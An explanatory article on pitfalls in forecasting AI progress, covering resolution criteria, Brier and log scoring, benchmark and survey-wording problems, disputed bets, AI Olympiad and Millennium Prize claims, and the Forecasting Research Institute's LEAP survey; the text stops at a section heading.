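# Pitfalls in forecasting AI progress: resolution criteria, benchmarks, track records and hype

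## How a forecast about AI is asked, settled and scored

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by a given time, and what will follow from it. Some forecasts concern narrow quantities, such as the best score on a particular test at the end of the year, or the revenue of companies that build AI models. Others give a *timeline*, the date at which AI will reach some broad level of ability, often called "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Governments, companies and researchers use forecasts to decide what to fund, regulate or prepare for. The forecasts come from tournaments, surveys, markets, bets and interviews, and they are hard to compare because they take such different forms, including probabilities, dates, ranges and remarks made on stage.

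Much of the theory for judging forecasts comes from meteorology, where people seldom argue over whether it rained, but people often argue over whether a predicted AI development has happened. A forecast about AI therefore means little without criteria for judging it later.

### From an idea to a question

Take an invented case. Someone wants to know whether AI will soon be able to do the everyday work of a software engineer. Nobody can settle that as it stands. Engineers do many things, "everyday" is elastic, and two honest people could look at the same model in a year's time and disagree. So the question writer looks for something checkable that ought to rise and fall with the capability, a step that forecasters call *operationalization*. The usual choice is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Suppose that a benchmark called Patch-500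 consists of 500 real software faults, and that the best model on January 1, 2027 repairs 72% of them, up from 60% a year earlier. The question becomes:

> Will any AI model score 90% or more on Patch-500 by December 31, 2027, with one attempt per fault, according to the benchmark's public leaderboard?

Most of those words are there to prevent later disputes. The phrase about one attempt matters because the number of attempts has decided whether a real score counted. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a survey that the website AI Digest had run about the coming year. One question concerned SWE-bench Verified, a real benchmark of 500 software problems. OpenAI had announced a score of 71.7% for its model o3, but the organisers refused to count it because they took it to be the best of five attempts. They reasoned that a working engineer generally cannot check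 each attempt against the hidden tests.

A question's *resolution criteria* are the written terms that decide its answer. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast, compares them to a legal contract, and they override any conflicting background text in the question. Metaculus' *Question writing* guide adds that the title should match the criteria and long details can go into the fine print. A person who reads only the title may therefore be forecasting something slightly different from what the criteria describe.

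A *resolver*, which can be a person, a panel or a published source, then applies the criteria. On Metaculus only the site's administrators can resolve a yes-or-no question, as Yes, No, Ambiguous (nobody can establish what happened) or Annulled (the facts are clear, but the question's wording doesn't cover them). Forecasters receive no score if the question is Ambiguous or Annulled. A source can also change after a question is written. The AI Digest respondents gave a probability that OpenAI would rate one of its models "High" for persuasion risk by the end of 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks with these ratings, so the organisers could no longer resolve the question.

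Where no objective measure exists, organisers sometimes settle the question by what a panel says at a later date, which is called *intersubjective resolution*. Participants are then forecasting the panel's opinion rather than the state of the world.

### Giving an answer

Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, look at Patch-500. Ana gives a 10% chance that a model reaches 90% in time, and Ben gives 30%.

The same question can also be phrased to have a numerical answer: what will the best score be on December 31, 2027? Metaculus lets people draw a probability curve over the possible values. Survey respondents more often give a few points on that curve, such as a median and the ends of a *prediction interval*. The forecaster thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below the median. The prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Ben's median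 is 86% and his 90% interval runs from 74% to 97%, which leaves a 5% chance on either side.

In October 2027 a model scores 91%, and nobody beats it before the deadline. The resolver marks the question Yes.

### The Brier score and the log score

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability that the event happens, and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Ana's score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben's is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. Brier's original 1950 version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles these scores, so scores from two publications are comparable only if both use the same version.

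The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened:

Log score = ln(p of the actual outcome)

Ana gets ln(0.10) = −2.30 and Ben gets ln(0.30) = −1.20. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses this convention, in which a higher score (closer to zero) is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) puts a minus sign in front, so that lower is better, as with the Brier score.

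| Forecast | Brier if it happens | Brier if it does not | Log if it happens | Log if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ana) | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 30% (Ben) | 0.49 | 0.09 | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The two rules differ most at the extremes. A forecast of 1% for the event would have a Brier score of 0.98, and one of 0.1% would have 0.998, which is only slightly worse. Their log scores would be −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of 0% for something that happens has a log score of minus infinity. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

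Why not simply award points equal to the probability placed on the right answer? Because that rewards exaggeration. Metaculus gives the example of a fair die and the question of whether it will land on six. A person who honestly forecasts 17% would average 0.72 points under the simple rule, and a person who pretends to believe 5% would average 0.80. Under the log score honesty wins, with an average of −0.45 against −0.54. Statisticians call a rule *strictly proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

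q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q. The second term does not depend on the forecaster and is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.05 for an event with a 5% chance. Anyone who mostly answers questions where one outcome is much more likely than the other will therefore get low Brier scores without much skill.

Ben beat Ana here, but one outcome is weak evidence that he judged better. If the true chance was 15%, Ana's forecast was closer to it and she was unlucky. Over many such questions, Ben would get the better average Brier score only if the true chance were above 20%, and the better average log score only if it were above about 18.6%. At 19%, Ana would win on the Brier score and Ben on the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently in this way, even with unlimited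 data.

Platforms add their own scoring rules. Metaculus averages each person's score over a question's whole life, counting zero for any time before their first forecast and any time between an early resolution and the scheduled close. Ben's score there would depend on when in 2027 he held his 30% forecast, whereas in a survey he would answer only once.

Ranges need a different scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, propose an interval score, where lower is better. It equals the width of the range, plus a penalty if the true value falls outside. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance of the miss. Ben's range of 74 to 97 contains the result of 91, so he scores 23. A third forecaster, Carla, gave 80 to 88. Her range is only 8 points wide, but the result is 3 points above it, so she scores 8 + 60 = 68.

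### Calibration, baselines and crowds

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If Ben is well calibrated and gives a 30% chance to each of a hundred events, about thirty of them should happen. About nine in ten of his 90% intervals should contain the true value. A single forecast isn't enough to judge someone's calibration.

Good calibration alone is not very useful. A forecaster who knows that a third of questions of some type resolve Yes can answer 33% every time and be well calibrated, but these forecasts don't help anyone tell which questions will resolve Yes. Gneiting and Raftery therefore also consider *sharpness*, which is how concentrated the forecasts are, and describe the goal as being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

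Judging a score also requires a *baseline forecast* to compare it with. This is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", that takes no insight to apply. For Patch-500, "no change" gives 72% at the end of 2027 and misses by 19 points. Adding another year's gain of 12 points gives 84% and misses by 7. Ben's median of 86% misses by 5, so he beat "no change" by 14 points but the trend by only 2. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus uses a flat 50% as its baseline and rescales the log score so that 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. On that scale, Ben's forecast earns −74 and Ana's −232, so both did worse than the baseline.

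Gneiting and Raftery give the general formula for a *skill score*:

Skill = (forecaster's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

A skill score equals 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one no better than the baseline, and less than 0 for one who does worse. Raw scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations, so they are not a fair comparison between two forecasters who chose their own questions.

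Most published numbers are *aggregate forecasts*, which combine many people's answers, often by taking the median. If five people say 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 95%, the median is 30% and the mean is 39%. The median would stay at 30% if the last person moved to 99%. Metaculus shows a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. According to Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, its consensus graph showed a median until August 2022 and now shows the mean of the most recent 40% of its active forecasters' current forecasts. Combining forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel, but it doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares, as Metaculus notes.

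### Where AI forecasts come from

Metaculus collects probabilities directly and scores them. On a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. Manifold uses play money, while Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Traders' profits and losses roughly measure how well they forecast, and anyone can compute a Brier score from the price history once a market has settled.

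In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together subject experts and *superforecasters*, people selected for top accuracy in earlier, mostly geopolitical, tournaments. Participants made forecasts about catastrophes as far ahead as 2100 and about some nearer events. The institute published an assessment of the near-term forecasts in September 2025, but the long-range ones have no scores. Since 2025 it has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the panel's questions cannot be scored yet because they fall due in 2030 or much later. The wave of June and July 2026, which the institute summarised in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, included a question about life expectancy in 2100.

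The AI Digest survey has a shorter horizon. Around the start of 2025, its 421 participants forecast benchmark scores, OpenAI's risk ratings, company revenues and public concern for the end of that year. The organisers then resolved the questions they could, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers the scored results. They announced a new edition in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. AI Impacts, a research group, asks researchers who have published at leading machine-learning conferences when AI will pass various milestones. Its surveys have no running score, and their most-quoted answers concern dates still in the future.

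Written scenarios tell the future as a story. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* assesses the scenario's numerical predictions for the first year, but Brier and log scores do not apply because a story does not give a probability for each event. Bets have a clear winner and loser if both sides agreed on criteria and a judge, but they give limited information about what each side believes. A person who risks $100 to win $300 presumably puts the chance of winning above 25%, but their estimate could be 30% or 90%.

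Company leaders mostly make predictions with a date but no probability, resolution criteria or resolver. To give such a prediction a Brier or log score, someone must first supply the missing parts, and that person has a good deal of influence over the score. Metaculus has pages that show public figures' predictions beside related questions on the site, though the related questions may have different terms.

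### Where error can enter

The Patch-500 question went smoothly. It could have gone wrong at any of these points:

1. The criteria and the capability can come apart. A model might repair 90% of the faults and still be a poor colleague, or be an excellent one that nobody submits to the leaderboard.
2. In a survey, a change of wording can change the answer, and a careless summary can change it again.
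3. The benchmark may be a bad ruler. Some tasks may have wrong answers, or the models may have seen them in training. Near the ceiling comes *saturation*, when scores no longer separate one model from another.
4. The trend that gave 84% depends on which year it starts from, which curve the forecaster draws and how long the curve holds.
5. People state dates too firmly and ranges too narrowly, as Carla did.
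6. A whole group can lean the same way, too high or too low, and the median will lean with it.
7. A fine track record can come from easy questions, a handful of questions or luck.
8. Excitement and commercial interest can colour a forecast when someone makes it, and colour the verdict when someone grades it.

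## When the resolution criteria come apart from the capability

A question can have precise terms and honest forecasters and still measure something other than what its readers want to know. One example is Metaculus' question on "weakly general AI", whose median people often quote as a date for AGI. Anthony (2020) posted the question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020, with a closing date in 2200. In the second half of 2026 it was still open, about 1,800 people had answered, and Metaculus showed a median of September 3, 2027.

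### Four conditions and one system

The title mentions a "weakly general AI system". The terms, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces in full, define that as a system that can do four things:

1. Pass a Turing test "of the type" needed for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, and do so reliably. In a Turing test a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person, and the Loebner Prize was a yearly contest of this kind.
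2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that uses ambiguous pronouns. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the system has to work out what "it" is.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test. It must work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
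4. Learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

A single unified system has to meet all four, not a bundle of separate programs. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays. Either a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers is enough. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. The question resolves to the date when someone first described the system in public, so the answer could be a date already past.

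Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a February 2026 tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. He counted three of the four conditions as met and only the Atari game as still unmet. But he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. Under the single-system rule, one model must meet all four conditions, so results from different models can't be added together.

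AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) faces the same difficulty with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It credits Astra with passing Turing's test based only on results from earlier GPT models, and warns that abilities spread across several systems don't show that one system has them all. Astra itself scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, so it should do well on the SAT. But meeting the SAT condition also depends on how many SAT exams were in its training data, which only OpenAI could say. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This suggests that it could meet the Atari condition without further scientific progress, but someone still has to run the test.

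The Turing condition is the hardest to define precisely. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post, reconstructs the format from the contest's old web pages. Four judges each held four 25-minute rounds, with one program and one person in each round, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post notes that even a perfect imitator would sometimes lose by chance. If every judge simply tossed a coin, the imitator would fool at least two of the four 69% of the time. A much worse program, with a 30% chance of fooling each judge, would still win 35% of the time. One contest would therefore be weak evidence of whether a system passes "reliably".

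The result behind Mollick's first tick came from a shorter test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat with a person and a program side by side, and a trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* notes that the judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses transcripts from Jones and Bergen's three-party tests, describes five-minute rounds. More recently, a model in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) met a preregistered standard for passing in Finnish, but the test had only 36 games. Judges ended with 17 correct verdicts, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, so their true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about a third to about two thirds.

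Metaculus' administrators have said they interpret the Loebner condition as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past contests asked Winograd-type questions. A quick chat with members of the public would not meet the condition under that interpretation.

### The slowest condition sets the date

Because one system must do everything, the question resolves no earlier than the date of the slowest condition. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four conditions a 90% chance of being met by some date. If they are independent, the chance of all four is

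0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

The chance is 90% if they all succeed or all fail together, but it can be as low as 60% if the four failures never coincide. The same four judgements are therefore compatible with any chance in that range.

The effect on a median date is larger. If each condition has an even chance of being met by the end of 2027 and they are independent, the chance of all four being met by then is about 6%. For an even chance of all four, each would need an 84% chance. If a forecaster estimates a date for each condition separately and then answers with a typical date among the four, the forecast will be much too early.

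In 2020 there was good reason to treat the four requirements as closely linked, because general progress in AI advances them all. By late 2026 much of what remains has little to do with ability: whether a company trains a model to pose as a person, whether it discloses its training data, and whether anyone bothers with a forty-year-old video game. These have no obvious common cause, so the lower figure now seems closer. The single-system rule reduces it further. If there is an 80% chance that someone combines the four abilities in one system and announces it, the estimate falls from 66% to 52%.

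The criteria can also be too easy to meet. A forum comment headed *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous* points out that someone could fine-tune one existing language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The model would then do all these tasks and could talk about them. That seems to satisfy the single-system rule, but the model might be no more general than before.

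Metaculus' stronger question, on the first "general AI system", removes some of these shortcuts but adds other obstacles. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which repeats the terms, describes a two-hour Turing test with images and audio as well as text. The blog Forecasting AI Futures notes that the system must also be able to assemble a model Ferrari. A system that could do all the world's office work but could not control a robot's hands would fail. In the second half of 2026, the median for this question was November 8, 2030. The three-year gap between the two questions' medians partly reflects the robotics requirement.

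Other questions depend on these dates. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median forecast was 28. If the weak AGI date is delayed because nobody has run the Atari test, the gap shrinks without any change in the pace of AI progress.

### Measures that disappear

Sometimes the contest or test that was supposed to settle a question ceases to exist. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019, in a changed format without the usual judges. Metaculus opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) for forecasts in September 2021. Five people answered, with a median of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous on October 27. The weakly general AI question avoided this problem because it includes the words "of the type", which allow an equivalent test, though people can still disagree about what is equivalent.

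The AI Digest survey lost a question in a similar way when OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it rates in its own models. According to Epoch AI, the median respondent had given a 40% chance that the rating would rise from "medium" to "high". That forecast can no longer be scored, whether or not models became much more persuasive during the year.

### Tests that nobody runs

More often, the test is possible but nobody has a reason to hold it. The market *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI can pass a "high quality, adversarial" Turing test. Its traders have noticed that no such test seems to be planned, except perhaps one in 2029 to settle a wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and that AI companies train their models not to pass themselves off as human. One trader sold their shares for this reason. Another thought that Kurzweil,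 who bet on the machines, should lose under the wager's exact terms, however capable the machines become.

A program can also fail by knowing too much. The forum post on the Loebner Prize quotes Steve Worswick, whose program won the contest's bronze medal in 2018, as saying that a program that gives the exact population of Norway doesn't seem very human. The post's guess is that fine-tuning or a good prompt could fix this, but an ordinary commercial model would fail as it stands. If such a question resolves "no", it may therefore be because no AI could seem human enough, or only because nobody tried to make one do so.

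Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* would resolve, if no result came out in time, to its author's probability that an engineer could get an existing AI to outperform the community with four months' work. This rule keeps the question about ability, but traders have to forecast the author's beliefs.

### Results that depend on what a laboratory publishes

A question about the best benchmark score by December 31 resolves on the best score that somebody measured and published, so the answer depends on what laboratories disclose as well as on what their models can do. Forecasters adjust for this, sometimes wrongly. Many AI Digest respondents expected laboratories to hold back high scores on Cybench, a benchmark of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, because such scores would suggest that a model could carry out attacks and would invite scrutiny.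 The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, but the best published score was 82%. Epoch AI thinks the expectation of secrecy was one of two main reasons for the gap.

The forecast for RE-Bench looked excellent, but the result used to judge it came from limited testing. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, scored so that 0 is the starting code and 1 is a human expert baseline. The median forecast was 1.1, and the organisers resolved the question at 1.13. That figure comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI considers it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if tested.

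The two missing tasks also matter because the tasks have different maximum scores, ranging from 1.25 to 2.53 according to Epoch AI. The average maximum is 1.82 over all seven tasks, but over five it could be between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which two are missing. So 1.13 on five tasks is not quite the same quantity as the one people forecast, and its near-perfect match with 1.1 is partly luck.

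### When a party to the bet is also the judge

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader that AI image generators would soon learn to put the right objects in the right places. They agreed on five odd scenes, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model given ten tries at each scene got every detail right at least once for three of the five. In September 2022 he announced that he had already won, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. The pictures showed robots in place of people, because Imagen would not draw people. His opponent and many readers also disputed whether some of the details were right, and Alexander withdrew the claim. The two sides settled the bet in his favour in 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-4o drew the scenes as written.

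Alexander was right about the direction of progress, and he won the bet with about two months to spare. But applying its terms, which had looked almost mechanical, still required someone to decide whether a robot could stand in for a farmer. The person who first decided this had money and reputation at stake.

Other markets let someone with a different interest decide how the question resolves. Manifold's *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* was based on a prediction for 2025 by the Forbes columnist Rob Toews, and its creator promised to follow Toews's conclusion even if he disagreed with it. The market resolved No, so Toews marked his own prediction as wrong. The creator felt free to bet because he had no power over the outcome. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, leaving traders who had already staked money to debate which terms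 should apply.

### One Olympiad, several answers

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that one of its models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main mathematics contest for school students. Both models scored 35 points out of 42. The contest's coordinators marked Google's answers, while former medallists recruited by OpenAI marked OpenAI's.

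AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions, counts the prediction of an "IMO gold medal" by 2025 as correct based on Google's score. That is a sensible reading, although neither model was a contestant or received a medal.

The best-known bet on the subject, between the prominent AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had more complicated terms. They disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance and chose the Olympiad as a test. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes their positions. Christiano gave a probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky one above 16%, that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in one of the years up to 2025, "under time controls etc. of grand challenge". Yudkowsky had written that the "technical capability" would exist, so a model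 could in principle have counted even if its owners never entered it.

The "etc." is ambiguous. It refers to the IMO Grand Challenge, which called for an open-source program, released before the contest, that writes its proofs in a form a computer can check. The two winning models were closed and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. Yudkowsky's side would have won if "etc." covers only conditions such as the time limit, but not if it covers all the Grand Challenge's rules. The market avoids this problem by resolving Yes if either man acknowledges that an AI has succeeded.

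| Question | What it takes to resolve Yes | After July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forecast Ledger | Gold by 2025 | Hit |
| Christiano–Yudkowsky market on Manifold | Either man acknowledges success | Depended on the two men |
| "Publicly-available LLM" question on Metaculus | Gold by a language model that the public can use | Still open |
| IMO Grand Challenge | Gold by an open-source program with computer-checkable proofs | Not met |

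All four questions could have the short title "AI wins Olympiad gold". Someone who compared their probabilities without reading the terms might conclude that forecasters disagreed about AI's mathematical ability, when they were partly answering questions about software releases.

### A proof is not a prize

Official recognition can come years after an achievement. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Before AI, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003, the institute announced the award in March 2010, and Perelman turned the money down. A forecasting question would have resolved in 2003 if it required a solution, in 2010 if it required the prize to be awarded, and never if it required Perelman to accept the money.

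The distinction became pressing for AI on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. He produced it with the company's model Claude and wrote it entirely in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026) reports that the team that maintains Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that the statement and the reasoning were correct.

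Proving the Riemann hypothesis does not immediately win the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the seven challenges. According to Techkoll's *Clay-institutet kallar Riemannbeviset historiskt men kräver mänsklig förståelse* (2026), the institute sees enormous historic significance in the announcement but also wants people to reach a rigorous understanding of the proof. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) adds that a computer's check alone does not satisfy the prize rules, which also require publication and then at least two years in which mathematicians come to accept the solution. Even if the two years had started on the day of release, the institute could not award the prize before late November 2028. A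 question on whether AI will help to prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026 therefore resolves Yes, while one on whether the institute will award the prize by then resolves No.

There is also a dispute over whether meeting the literal terms is enough to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that solutions to the equations can break down, or "blow up", in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and that the mathematicians who coordinated them contributed no expertise in the subject. The official problem statement allows an external force, but critics regard using one designed to cause a blow-up as a loophole. The institute said that the problem appeared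 to be solved but that it would take its time evaluating the proof. OpenAI does not intend to seek the prize. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof for the case without a force, but they have not yet released a crucial computation.

A third problem shows that a solution can also be partial. In October OpenAI proved in Lean that Yang–Mills theory, which describes the force that binds quarks inside protons, exists as a mathematical object. The prize also requires a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", which remains unproven.

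Smaller forecasts face the same gap between achieving a result and having it recognized. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of theorems, the author at first judged the prediction plainly wrong, then found the case more ambiguous than expected. Getting a paper accepted by such a journal takes longer than proving a theorem worthy of it.

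### Strict terms and loose terms

Replacing precise criteria with expert judgment can also cause problems. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* referred to the Metaculus question but would resolve Yes only if "industry experts" agreed that weak AGI had arrived. One trader still treated the strict terms as binding and bet No because of Montezuma's Revenge and the single-system rule. Another was interested but refused to bet because they considered industry experts biased.

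Events in September 2026 suggest this trader had a point. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Both lead companies that profit from the idea. AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. Anyone resolving a market based on expert agreement would have to decide whether these two counted as experts and how many others had to agree. Brockman's remark does not settle the Metaculus question either, because he did not say that Astra meets the four conditions.

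Strict resolution criteria can replace an important idea with a trivial one. The sceptical forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that a bad operationalization of intelligence is worse than none, and compares it to defining happiness as the number of times a person smiles in a day. This is a fair criticism of anyone who reads "September 2027" as the date of AGI. It is a less convincing reason to leave the idea vague, because nobody could then be shown to be wrong about it.

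The faults of strict resolution criteria are visible in advance. Anyone reading the criteria in 2020 could have seen that the Atari condition might delay resolution, and readers can still allow for that when interpreting the median forecast. The faults of loose criteria tend to appear only when something happens and people with money or reputations at stake argue about whether it counts. But people who see only a question's title and date can't tell from the phrase "weakly general AI" that the criteria include Montezuma's Revenge.

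## How survey wording changes the answer that gets reported

Survey questions have the same problems with terms as other forecasting questions. In addition, most people read about the results in a summary, which may describe a different question from the one respondents answered.

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced the first results from its LEAP panel and wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had not asked the experts for that probability.

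The full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gives the actual wording on page 104, some seventy pages after the finding. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Respondents then estimated what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts estimated 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow".

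### A belief, a verdict and a share of the vote

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, that doesn't reveal how likely the forecaster thinks the candidate is to win the election. A blogger who writes as titotal then worked through the problem and separated three questions:

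- What is the chance that AI progress will be rapid?
- What is the chance that the panel will pick "rapid"?
- What share of the panel will pick "rapid"?

Respondents saw a question about what share of the panel would choose "rapid". But the institute's main text reported the result as the chance of rapid progress, and a footnote described it as the chance that panellists would choose "rapid".

The three answers can differ a good deal even for someone who reasons perfectly. To keep the sums short, suppose that progress will be either rapid or slow, and that a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel will pick "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the time if it is not. Her chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then

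0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

So she should answer 36%, although she believes the chance of rapid progress is 23%. If she trusts the panel more and expects it to be wrong only 10% of the time in either case, she should still answer 28%. Because she thinks slow progress is more likely, she expects the panel to wrongly report rapid progress more often than miss it. Her answer would match her belief only if she expected both mistakes to be equally common, for example if the panel missed rapid progress 10% of the time when it happened and wrongly reported it 3% of the time when it didn't.

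The panel's share requires one more step. Imagine a panel of 57 people (the real one has more than 300 experts). The respondent expects 49 of them to pick "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 11 if it is slow. She may give only one number, and the best number depends on how the organisers will score it. If they use the squared error, she should give the average of the two cases, weighted by their chances:

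0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11 ≈ 19.7 panellists, or 35% of the panel

If they use the absolute error, the size of the miss, she should instead give the median, which is 11 panellists, or 19%. Raising her answer from 11 to 12 would bring it closer to the truth in 23% of cases and move it further away in 77%.

LEAP scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is 35%. By the same calculation, someone who shared her expectations about the panel but answered 23% would give rapid progress only about a 6% chance.

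Bouchard gave the example of someone who sees a 51% chance that a volcano will erupt by 2050 and has to predict what percentage of volcanologists will then agree that it erupted. Almost all of them or almost none will agree, so Bouchard reasoned that the person should answer 100%, or 0% if the chance is 49%. That is right if answers are scored by absolute error, but under squared error the best answers are 51% and 49%, the same as the probabilities. The institute's first reading of its own result would therefore have been correct if respondents understood the scoring and expected the panel to be both unanimous and right. They had less reason to expect that for "rapid progress", which is much harder to recognise than an eruption.

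It's also doubtful that many respondents did any of this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what respondents had to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. The institute left another question, about students' use of AI, out of its analysis because so many people had misinterpreted it. The 23% is probably a mixture of answers to all three questions, in unknown proportions.

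### The correction and the defence

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The number is the same, but it is no longer presented as a probability of rapid progress.

The institute's researchers defended the question's design with the usual argument for intersubjective resolution. People in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, but a panel vote gives the organisers a result to score forecasts against, so they can identify and reward accurate forecasters. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that a panel is more trustworthy than any one member. He imagined a stubborn expert called Bob who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's estimate of what his colleagues will say might still be useful, even though his own opinion is worth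 little.

titotal replied that a single number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of his colleagues. A forecast that half the panel will say "rapid" might come from someone who thinks progress is a coin toss and the panel will judge it correctly. It might equally come from someone who expects the panellists to answer at random.

Karger also thought critics were overemphasizing one question, since the report had five main findings and several pieces of evidence for each. titotal accepted that the other findings stood. Still, only a handful of the 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, and many readers cared most about this one. The institute could have first asked experts for their own probability, which it could never score, and then asked them what the panel would say.

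### When "slow" is already ambitious

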